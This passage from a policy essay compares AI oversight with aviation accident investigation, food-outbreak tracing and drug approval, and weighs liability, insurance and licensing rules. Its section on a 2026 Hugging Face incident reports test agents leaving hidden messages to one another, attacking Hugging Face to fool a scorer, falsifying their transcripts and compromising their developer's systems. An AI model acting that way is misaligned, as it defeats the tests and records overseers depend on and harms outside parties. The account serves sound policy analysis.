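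Staffing is the hardest question to answer well because expertise is scarce. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, and some still own shares in one. A rule requiring them to sell the shares is easy to write but can be hard to follow when the company isn't publicly traded. A long ban on working for developers after they leave would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also discourage good people from becoming auditors. The FAA delegated work to Boeing's engineers partly because it had too few of its own, and an AI regulator with too few experts would face the same choice. If it had to rely on a developer's staff, it could at least approve each person, require them to report dangers directly to the regulator, and have another team repeat some of their work.

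Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has inspected the accountants of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Companies still choose and pay their accountants, but the inspectors can examine the accountants' files and fine them. A non-profit body would write standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This oversight would provide something like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

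Political control would remain a problem even with private auditors. The American government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities. Officials could put similar pressure on private auditors, called independent verification organizations in the bills that would license them, by threatening their licences. Clear grounds for withdrawing a licence, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make that harder.

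## Reporting and investigating accidents

A regulator that helped to cause an accident has a reason to blame somebody else. Congress was slow to deal with this problem in aviation. From 1926 the Commerce Department both regulated flying and investigated crashes. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress created the board in 1967 but placed it inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. A 1974 law removed it from the department. The NTSB quotes Congress as reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from all others.

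Airlines must report an accident to the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board can demand documents and testimony. Its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps the investigation focused on causes rather than on who should pay. The board can only recommend changes, and the FAA must reply within 90 days but can refuse to make them.

### TWA Flight 514

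On 1 December 1974, high winds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and a TWA Boeing 727 diverted to Dulles. When it was 44 miles out, a controller cleared the crew for the approach. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once, but that height was safe only much closer to the airport. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, 25 miles from Dulles. After this crash, the FAA required Don Bateman's ground warning device.

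The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traces the crash to a misunderstanding about who was responsible for avoiding the mountain. Pilots had come to rely on controllers with radar for safe heights, and the captain assumed that a clearance without a height limit meant the way down was free of obstacles. But the controller considered the flight to be doing its own navigation, which made the crew responsible for avoiding terrain. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart but decided that it did not apply to him. About half an hour before the crash, another crew received a similar clearance, asked what height was safe, and landed without trouble.

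Six weeks earlier, a crew from a different airline had made the same descent and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline learned of the incident through a new scheme that let its pilots report mistakes anonymously and without punishment. It investigated, spoke to the Dulles tower and warned its own pilots, but it saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and nobody warned TWA's pilots. Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report hazards to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The Air Force and TWA itself had also warned the FAA directly that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach".

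The NTSB sent the FAA 14 recommendations. One of them, reproduced in the FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974*, was to make controllers issue a safety warning when they saw an aircraft in danger, which had until then been a matter for their own judgment. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* lists five changes that followed the crash. Each one addressed something the investigators had found:

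| What went wrong | What the FAA changed |
|---|---|
| The clearance had no height limit | Controllers must give one on this type of approach |
| The captain had doubts but did not ask | Pilots must ask if they are unsure what a clearance means |
| The controller noticed the low altitude too late | Radar software alerts controllers when an aircraft leaves its expected height |
| The crew's first ground warning came seven seconds before impact | Airliners must carry a device that warns earlier |
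| One airline knew of the danger and others did not | A national system collects reports of incidents |

The FAA ordered the warning devices and set up incident reporting before the board adopted its final report on 26 November 1975, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The deadline for the devices was 1 December 1975, exactly a year after the crash. The FAA says these devices and their successors helped to cut crashes into terrain from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million.

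The board approved its report by three to two. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, which it attributed to unclear procedures, and named the FAA's years of inaction as a contributing factor. The dissenters put more of the blame on the controller, and the report printed their reasons in full. The FAA would probably not have published either account if it had been investigating itself.

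### Why pilots confess to NASA

The FAA's first reporting programme, in May 1975, asked pilots to report their mistakes directly to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The FAA soon decided that someone else should receive the reports. An FAA circular quoted by NASA says this would protect reporters' anonymity and so "increase the flow of information". NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

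A pilot who strays from an assigned height, for example, can describe what happened on a form. A NASA analyst removes anything that could identify the pilot, and if the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In return, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence for the mistake, provided that:

- it was not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
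- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sends the report within ten days.

If a report falls outside this protection, for example because it concerns a crime, NASA sends it to the authorities with the names included. The FAA can still act on evidence from other sources. The scheme therefore gives ordinary pilots a good reason to report while doing little to protect reckless ones.

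NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million reports, with more than 10,000 arriving in a typical month. In February 2026, 8,846 arrived. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of that month's reports, and private pilots and flight attendants sent most of the rest. Controllers sent about 260, as did mechanics. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts in total, roughly one for every 280 reports.

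The reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them. Reporting is also voluntary, so if reports about a confusing runway sign double in a year, the sign may have become more confusing, or a pilots' union may have reminded its members to file reports. NASA credits the reports with contributing to several safety rules, including the 1981 ban on unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented.

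### Tracing an outbreak

Food investigators often start work when people are already ill and nobody knows why. Someone who eats contaminated ice cream may not fall ill for weeks, and the other victims may live in different states. Since 1996, American public health laboratories have used a network called PulseNet to share genetic fingerprints of the bacteria they find in patients. They now read nearly all of the bacteria's DNA, which in *Listeria* is about three million letters long. If samples from two patients differ by only a few letters, the bacteria probably came from the same source. Investigators then ask the patients what they ate and look for the same strain in food and factories.

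In early 2015, South Carolina officials found *Listeria* in Blue Bell ice cream during routine testing. The finding led investigators to five patients who had fallen ill at one Kansas hospital over the course of a year, three of whom had died. Investigators then searched stored DNA fingerprints of the bacteria and linked five more patients, in three other states and as far back as 2010, to a Blue Bell factory in Oklahoma. No doctor treating one of those patients could have seen the pattern. FDA inspectors later found that the company's own tests had been detecting *Listeria* at the Oklahoma factory since 2013.

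This method works without anyone admitting fault, because the bacteria in the patient provide the evidence. AI models leave less dependable evidence. When an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital may have records of the intrusion, but it usually needs the developer's logs to establish which model was responsible.

Aviation and food safety depend on much the same conditions to learn from failure:

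- Small failures happen often enough to reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster.
- Records of them survive, whether in a cockpit recorder or a laboratory freezer.
- Somebody has a duty to report the serious ones.
- People who report their own mistakes have some protection.
- An investigator has a legal right to see the evidence.

Two incidents in 2026 show how far AI meets them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

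In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

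Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist produced a joint report, which appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Their position was very different from that of the investigators at Mount Weather:

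| | TWA Flight 514 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators? | The law gave the job to the NTSB | OpenAI invited them |
| Who set the scope? | The NTSB | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| How long did it take? | Almost a year | Six days on site, and four weeks in all |
| What could they see? | Wreckage, recordings, documents and testimony at a public hearing | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews with nine of its researchers |
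| Who could remove material? | The board decided what to publish | OpenAI could remove anything not already public |
| Did they examine the overseer? | Yes, and they criticised the FAA | No, OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were out of scope |

OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had to. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which are records of each agent's actions and written reasoning. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and brought the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues checked the collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking in it for the agents that had written them. They concluded that it covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. As usual, METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

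The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

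The larger gaps were in the scope the investigators had agreed to. It excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of some of OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. An equivalent report on Flight 514 would have explained why the crew descended but left out the FAA's procedures. Shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had called for independent root cause investigations to determine whether particular training runs had encouraged an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

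Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about being invited back. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms. The reader wanted companies to allow "NTSB-level access" and, if they refused, a law requiring it after serious incidents.

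### The Medicare portal

The second case is mainly about delay in responding to access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September.

The two delays have different remedies. A duty to report within a fixed number of days could have shortened the delay between August and September, but not the one between June and August, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A deadline that starts when the company finds out could even encourage companies not to look very hard.

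Some AI laws and bills already set deadlines for reporting incidents, but the date the count starts matters as much as the number of days. The FAA's rule gives pilots ten days to report a mistake, counted from the mistake or from the date when the pilot "became aware or should have been aware" of it (quoted in NASA, 2021). An AI law could use the same test. A regulator would then ask whether a competent developer would have found the incident in its logs sooner, which would give developers a reason to keep good logs and search them.

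In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack and said so publicly within days. A government department or a small clinic might not notice an attack until the developer told it. Until then, it would not know to change its passwords, check its records or warn the people whose data it held. That is the best argument for telling the victim straight away, even if the full explanation takes months.

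### An accident investigator for AI

Small AI failures are common, and the records of them can be more detailed than an aircraft's. A cockpit voice recorder captures what the pilots said, while an AI agent's transcript can include every command it gave and the reasoning it wrote down, although that reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. But developers decide how long to keep these records, and they have none when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

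Sharing what companies learn is harder. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted that the best-known public database of AI incidents recorded actual harms but not near misses. They proposed that developers report both to government, and that only developers who contribute receive the safety information others provide. Under this arrangement, TWA would probably have heard about the near miss at Dulles. American airlines agreed not to compete on safety, and have shared safety data through a common body since the late 1990s. Higgins recommends a similar body for AI in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. He would also give users a button to report bad answers, which would help with visible mistakes, but users cannot see what an agent does during a test inside a company.

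NASA's protection for pilots who report mistakes would transfer only partly to AI. Removing a pilot's name works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that an account of 1,200 agents on a secret message board would identify the company anyway. A company may also profit from carelessness, whereas a pilot gains little from it and shares the passengers' danger. It would make more sense to offer individual engineers confidentiality and protection from dismissal, and to give companies at most a reduced fine for promptly reporting honest mistakes.

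The largest gap is the lack of a specialist body to investigate accidents. Prosecutors and congressional committees can demand a company's documents, but they are usually looking for someone to punish or a law to pass. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called for a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017. The closest the United States has come to trying one was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 on the model of the NTSB. In 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, some of its members worked for technology companies, and it sat inside the Department of Homeland Security. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese intrusion.

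A stronger investigative body would have its own law, permanent staff and the right to copy logs and models before anyone could alter them. It would also need to examine the regulator, if AI ever gets one. The company could still take part, as TWA and Boeing did in the investigation of Flight 514, because its engineers know the system best. One drawback is that investigators would hold trade secrets and details that could help attackers, so they would have to keep some findings private. Another is that protecting reports from use in lawsuits would encourage frankness but make it harder for victims to prove their case. Neither drawback seems serious enough to justify letting a company decide which questions an investigator may ask about it.

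### If the first accident is too large

The aviation industry learned from more than 89,000 accidents that killed about 185,000 people, according to Higgins. Each crash threatened only a small fraction of the population, so there was always another chance to learn. Whether AI offers the same chance depends on how often a given kind of failure becomes a catastrophe.

Suppose that a fraction p of such failures are catastrophic, and that people report a fraction r of the rest. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one reported warning comes before the first catastrophe is

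r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + p)

With invented figures, the results are:

| Share of failures that are catastrophic | One in ten near misses reported | All near misses reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 9% | 50% |

Better reporting helps a great deal, but when half of the failures are catastrophic, even perfect reporting gives only a 50% chance of a warning before a catastrophe. Somebody also has to act on the warning. The near miss at Dulles was a clear warning and one airline understood it, but 92 people still died six weeks later.

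Agents that escape from a test are probably closer to the top row of the table. They have escaped several times without causing a catastrophe, and each episode has given developers something to fix. An engineered pathogen may be closer to the bottom row, since a failed attempt might stay secret and a successful one could kill millions. Investigating afterward would be too late for dangers like that, so safety would have to come from checks before training or release. Even with escaping agents, further warnings are not guaranteed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

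## What approval costs, and whether liability could do the job

Checks before release could prevent disasters that investigators can only explain afterwards, but a regulator that approves products can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a dangerous product or refuse a good one that would benefit people. Delay is a milder form of wrong refusal, because people go without a good product until the regulator decides. Without better evidence, a regulator can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common.

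People blame officials more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. In 1982 the FDA used a new fast procedure to approve Oraflex, an arthritis drug that killed 11 people in the United States and about 60 in Britain. Critics called for stricter regulation, although some patients said Oraflex had helped them in a way that other drugs had not. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) reports the usual explanation, that the press covers the victims of a bad drug, while the victims of a delay are largely anonymous. If a man dies of a heart attack while a useful drug is under review, his family will probably never connect his death with the FDA.

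Uncertainty makes regulators more cautious. Wardell, a pharmacologist, pointed out that a new drug can go from a few hundred or a few thousand patients in trials to several million in its first year on sale. A new AI model can reach millions of people even faster. But patients who know what they are waiting for can counter this bias towards caution by protesting, as more than a thousand AIDS patients and activists did outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988.

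### What the drug studies found

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of approval is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs work. The law also removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency control over human trials. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963–1970.

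To estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the law, Peltzman used pre-1962 figures to build a model that predicted the number from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that patients lost much more by going without the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

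The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so Peltzman's result holds only if his model correctly predicted a recovery without the law. Gieringer, himself a critic of the FDA, notes that other countries had a similar decline and that companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. He also doubts that sales measure a drug's benefit, since worthless medicines have often sold well.

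A worldwide slowdown cannot be the whole explanation, though, and the law probably caused much of the fall. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Another economist, Steven Wiggins, estimated from 1970s data that regulation had cut the number of new drugs by 60%.

The bigger limitation for AI is that Peltzman studied a requirement to prove that drugs work. Drugs already needed approval for safety before 1962, and his 1973 paper left safety out. His result is therefore more a warning about requiring developers to prove that their models are useful, as AI Now would like, than about requiring them to prove that the models are safe.

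Gieringer tried to count lives instead of money. His most striking case is timolol, a heart drug of the type called beta blockers. The FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after a study had shown it worked. The FDA estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so by that estimate the seven-month delay led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. If the delay is counted from 1974, when there was already some evidence for beta blockers, the figure is 45,000 to 70,000.

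These numbers assume that every patient who could benefit would have received the drug at once. Gieringer mentions that doctors made little use of blood pressure drugs for years after approval. He also concedes that doctors could legally have prescribed propranolol, another beta blocker already on sale, for the same purpose, though they were reluctant to do so without the FDA's approval.

He estimated that delaying all new drugs by one year causes 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths per decade, using "best guess" figures for how much drugs had reduced deaths from each disease. He compared this with three drug disasters of the 1960s that the United States largely avoided. Thalidomide alone might have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 more babies if the FDA had approved it.

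The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when news of the birth defects arrived from Europe. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA might well have approved it eventually, and quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 law would not have kept it off the market. Gieringer found that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger. The delay protected Americans because other countries had used the drug first. An AI regulator could also wait and learn from a model's use in other countries, but waiting would protect its own country only from harms that stay where the model is used.

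The harm from delay also varies greatly with the product. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic study, found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". An approval system for AI would need a similar fast route for urgent cases, such as a model that could help stop an epidemic or a cyberattack already under way.

### The case against an "FDA for AI"

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, replied that delay would create an "invisible graveyard" of people whom a better model could have saved. It points out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas AI models are often released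 and replaced within 10 to 15 months. Because a general-purpose model can read scans, detect fraud and help discover drugs, holding one back could slow the whole economy. The essay also argues that requiring approval for software that produces speech might be unconstitutional.

Some of this is persuasive, but the time comparison is misleading. The 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, and the FDA's final review takes only six to ten months of that. Much of the rest is research and trials, whose nearest equivalents in AI are training and testing. A six-month review would still be long for an AI model, but a review of a few weeks would be much less of a problem.

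The essay also counts the people who died waiting for drugs but not those whom approval protected. A patient with an untreatable disease has nothing to take while the FDA deliberates, but a company waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one. Users lose only the new model's improvement over the old one during the delay, which may be large for a scientist working at the limits of what models can do but is small for somebody writing a letter.

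The AI Now Institute argues that approval would make companies look for harm before the public is exposed to it. The institute also worries about "check-box certification" and about officials neglecting the laws they already have. Out of Control accepts voluntary government testing and thinks it reasonable for people who defend computer systems to get powerful models early. That means everyone else gets them later, so the essay accepts some delay when the danger is concrete enough.

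The best support for these worries came from the government's own conduct. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argued in June 2026 that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory approval in practice. The administration had withdrawn Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seemed to be available only to a few American companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, so the post predicted that officials would refuse every request until they had a standard. That prediction was too gloomy, since the measure against Fable was short-lived and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. But developers cannot plan for approval without knowing what it requires.

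In July, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

### When approval is worth the delay

A simple rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Approving a model before release is worthwhile if

p × d × H > B + (1 − p) × w × R

On the left is the harm that approval prevents:

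- p is the chance that the model is dangerous;
- d is the chance that the regulator detects the danger;
- H is the harm the model would do.

On the right is what approval costs:

- B is the benefit lost to delay;
- w is the chance that the regulator refuses a safe model;
- R is the loss from such a refusal.

As an invented example, suppose a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of harm, the regulator would detect half of all dangerous models, and approval would cause a one-month delay costing $1 billion. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, approval would prevent an expected p × $500 billion of harm. If the regulator never refused a safe model, approval would be worthwhile when p was above 0.2%. If it refused 1% of safe models, at a cost of $100 billion each, the expected cost would rise to about $2 billion, and p would have to be above about 0.4%.

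The answer moves a great deal when the inputs do:

| Change to the example with wrong refusals | Chance of danger must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The delay lasts six months and costs $6 billion | 1.4% |
| The regulator detects only 10% of dangerous models | 2.0% |
| The regulator refuses 10% of safe models | 2.2% |
| All three of these changes together | 14.5% |
| The harm is $10 billion instead of $1,000 billion | 33% |

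A slow and unskilled regulator can therefore do more harm than good even when the danger is real.

Nobody knows p. Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives no number but puts the chance of a catastrophe "on the low side" in his survey of proposed rules, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). Both are describing the risk from AI as a whole, but the rule uses the risk from one model. If developers release 50 more frontier models, each equally likely to cause the catastrophe, a total risk of 25% comes to about 0.6% per model, which is enough to justify requiring approval in the example. A total risk of 5% comes to about 0.1% per model, which is not enough unless the harm is several times larger. Two people who accept the same rule could therefore disagree about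 requiring approval only because they estimate p differently.

A regulator could learn something about d by hiding dangerous behaviour in practice models and counting how often its examiners found it, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one nobody has imagined. The benefit lost to delay is the easiest input to estimate, because developers know what they expect to earn, but their sales leave out much of what users gain. Wrong refusals are the hardest to learn from, because the danger of a wrongly approved model may become apparent in use, while a refused model is never used and so its safety is never tested that way. The $100 billion is probably too high for most refusals, since a developer could usually fix the problem and apply again.

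H includes only the harm that a refusal would prevent, so it is smaller if the developer can quickly switch the model off or if an equally capable one is available elsewhere. But developers who expect an examination may build safer models to begin with, a benefit that the rule leaves out.

### Small firms, foreign rivals and stale expertise

Approval can also change who builds AI. If the paperwork costs $10 million, a company with sales of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, but one with sales of $20 million spends half. Similarly, by the 1970s drug companies were not bringing some potentially useful treatments, known as "orphan drugs", to the American market because approval would have cost more than the drugs could earn. *Out of Control* predicts that start-ups, universities and developers of free software will suffer most.

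Legislators can address this by exempting small firms. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require ongoing assessment by licensed private auditors only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Another concern in the newsletter is a shortage of auditors. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the wait would have the same effect as a ban. An exemption based on size would also cover a small firm with a dangerous model. It would be better to base the exemption on a test of what the model can do, if a regulator could find a cheap one.

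Much of the opposition from business comes from fear of foreign competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules for medical AI that err "in either direction" could delay treatments, discourage investment and give away American leadership. The Chamber is therefore not simply arguing for weak rules. In the 1970s American drug companies increasingly launched new products abroad first, and some built factories there because they could not export unapproved drugs.

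How strongly a rule pushes developers abroad depends on what it controls. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans whether it is based in Switzerland or New Jersey, so it cannot avoid the rule by moving. A rule about selling AI models would work the same way. A rule about training them would give developers more reason to leave, but some of the dangers arise during training. Neither rule would restrain a foreign developer that does not need American customers, and if it publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. National approval cannot replace an agreement between governments in dealing with that danger.

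The third difficulty is that a regulator's knowledge goes out of date. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. According to Hyperdimensional, the administration hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, the government's evaluator, then fired that person within days.

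Lorica thinks even the wording of a rule can be a problem. He asks whether a law banning AI that improves itself would cover a programming assistant that improves the software used in training.

Congress could write aims into the law, such as preventing a model from helping to make a pathogen, and let the regulator revise the tests every few months. But frequent revisions make it harder for developers to learn the requirements early enough to meet them. The regulator could compromise by fixing the tests for each model when training begins, with an exception for newly discovered dangers. That would help only if the regulator had people who could write good tests.

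### How liability works

Liability avoids most of these problems because it lets a company release what it likes and makes it pay for the harm it causes. No official has to predict the harm beforehand, and nobody has to wait for approval. To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and caused the damage as a result. Product liability law can also make a company responsible for a defective product, sometimes without proof that it was careless.

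Reasonable care can require more than common industry practice. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that, as was common, had no working radio receiver. The court still found its owners at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that the tug lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that left out a cheap and effective test could not excuse itself by saying that its rivals did the same. Courts may therefore use voluntary safety standards to judge what was reasonable, which can give those standards some legal force.

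In the earlier example of two competing firms, skipping the tests gained a firm 2 and caused outsiders an average loss of 4. Each firm would test if victims could recover their full losses, but would go back to skipping the tests if victims recovered less than half. Victims may recover little because they never find out what harmed them, cannot afford a lawyer, or cannot prove the cause.

Cause is likely to be especially hard to prove with AI. If a criminal uses three models to plan an attack on a hospital, each developer can blame the other two, the criminal, or the hospital's poor security. Nuclear law deals with part of this problem by holding a plant's operator liable for harm that intruders cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want a similar principle for AI developers. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for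 people harmed by AI to prove their case, but abandoned it in early 2025.

Very large harms create a different problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model that might cause $1,000 billion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution would make the disaster less likely by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the company, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $50 billion. Its shareholders are even better protected, since they can legally lose no more than they invested.

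### What insurance changes

Compulsory insurance could make such a company take the precaution. If the company had to insure itself for $300 billion, the precaution would reduce expected claims by about $3 billion, and an insurer that understood this could lower the premium by about the same amount. The company would then save money by spending the $2 billion. The insurer, like the nuclear industry's, would also have its own reason to care how well the company was run.

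Probably no insurer would sell that much cover. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are none yet from an AI catastrophe. They also rely on customers not all having accidents at once, but a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day.

American nuclear power faced a similar problem, and Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Kierans and colleagues explain that the act caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get. Victims would receive some compensation quickly, but they or the taxpayer would bear any damage above the cap, so the industry has less reason to prevent it.

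Kierans and colleagues still see a use for a liability cap as a reward for developers that accept strict safety standards and certification by a federal body. They cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field, which found that good records of safety management can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. AI insurers would need much the same tests and audits as a regulator to tell careful developers from careless ones. Insurance could pay for some of that work, but the science behind it would be just as hard.

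### Existing law, new law, or both

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said of AI at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, "We don’t need any new laws. We don’t need new regulations," according to Stanciuc (2026) in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He regards safety as a problem for engineers rather than lawyers. He said that a company should not launch a product it does not trust, and that market forces already push companies to hold such products back. RBC-Ukraine's *Закони не потрібні* adds that he considers existing product liability law enough to cover the risks. His host, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, told AI companies to regulate themselves or get sued, as Herrera (2026) put it in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*.

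Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips, so Huang has an obvious interest. Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) offers better reasons to doubt his view. In 2024 a fault at the security company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had strong commercial reasons to avoid this, but market forces cannot make a company hold back a product that it wrongly believes is safe. Infobae also mentions that Meta paid $18 billion to settle a case about harm to children on its social networks. This partly supports Huang, because it shows that existing law can cost a rich company a lot of money, but the payment came after the children had been harmed.

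Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, agrees with Huang that existing laws cover AI, but wants governments to enforce them much more forcefully. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, says investigators should not simply accept OpenAI's assurances that break-ins and other harms were unintended. Both appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, which treats enforcement of existing laws as the start of regulation. Common Dreams goes further, calling for licensing, independent testing, liability and financial guarantees together.

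Liability and approval suit different sizes of harm, which strengthens the case for having both. In the approval example, if a model could do $10 billion of damage, approval would be worthwhile only if the chance of the model being dangerous were at least one in three. A developer worth $50 billion could pay for that damage, so the courts could give it a good reason to be careful. If the damage were $1,000 billion, the same developer could pay for only a twentieth of it, but approval would be worthwhile even if the chance of danger were only about 0.4%.

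Lawmakers would also have to decide whether approval protects a company from lawsuits. American law varies by product. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2008, FDA approval has shielded makers of the riskiest medical devices from many lawsuits, but in 2009 the Court let a patient sue a drug maker over inadequate warnings on an approved drug. If AI followed the rule for devices, people harmed by a wrongly approved system could be unable to sue. Under the rule for drugs, developers would still have a reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

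## The regulators proposed and the rules in force by late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to seek permission before releasing a frontier model. But companies and legislators had drafted several detailed plans for a regulator, a few states had their own laws, and the European Union and China already had rules in force. Nearly all the American plans call for independent testing and a power to block dangerous models, but the kinds of testing and power they describe differ considerably.

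Under most of the American proposals, an AI model could go on sale even if the regulator did nothing. The same is true of a new biscuit, which doesn't need FDA review, whereas a new airliner can't enter service until the FAA approves it.

### What the companies have asked for

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. Until then he had favoured laws that only made developers disclose their safety tests, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers a stricter law should address. He changed his mind after Anthropic's model Mythos Preview turned out to be a serious threat to computer security. Under his plan, the largest models would go through compulsory tests for four dangers:

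- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
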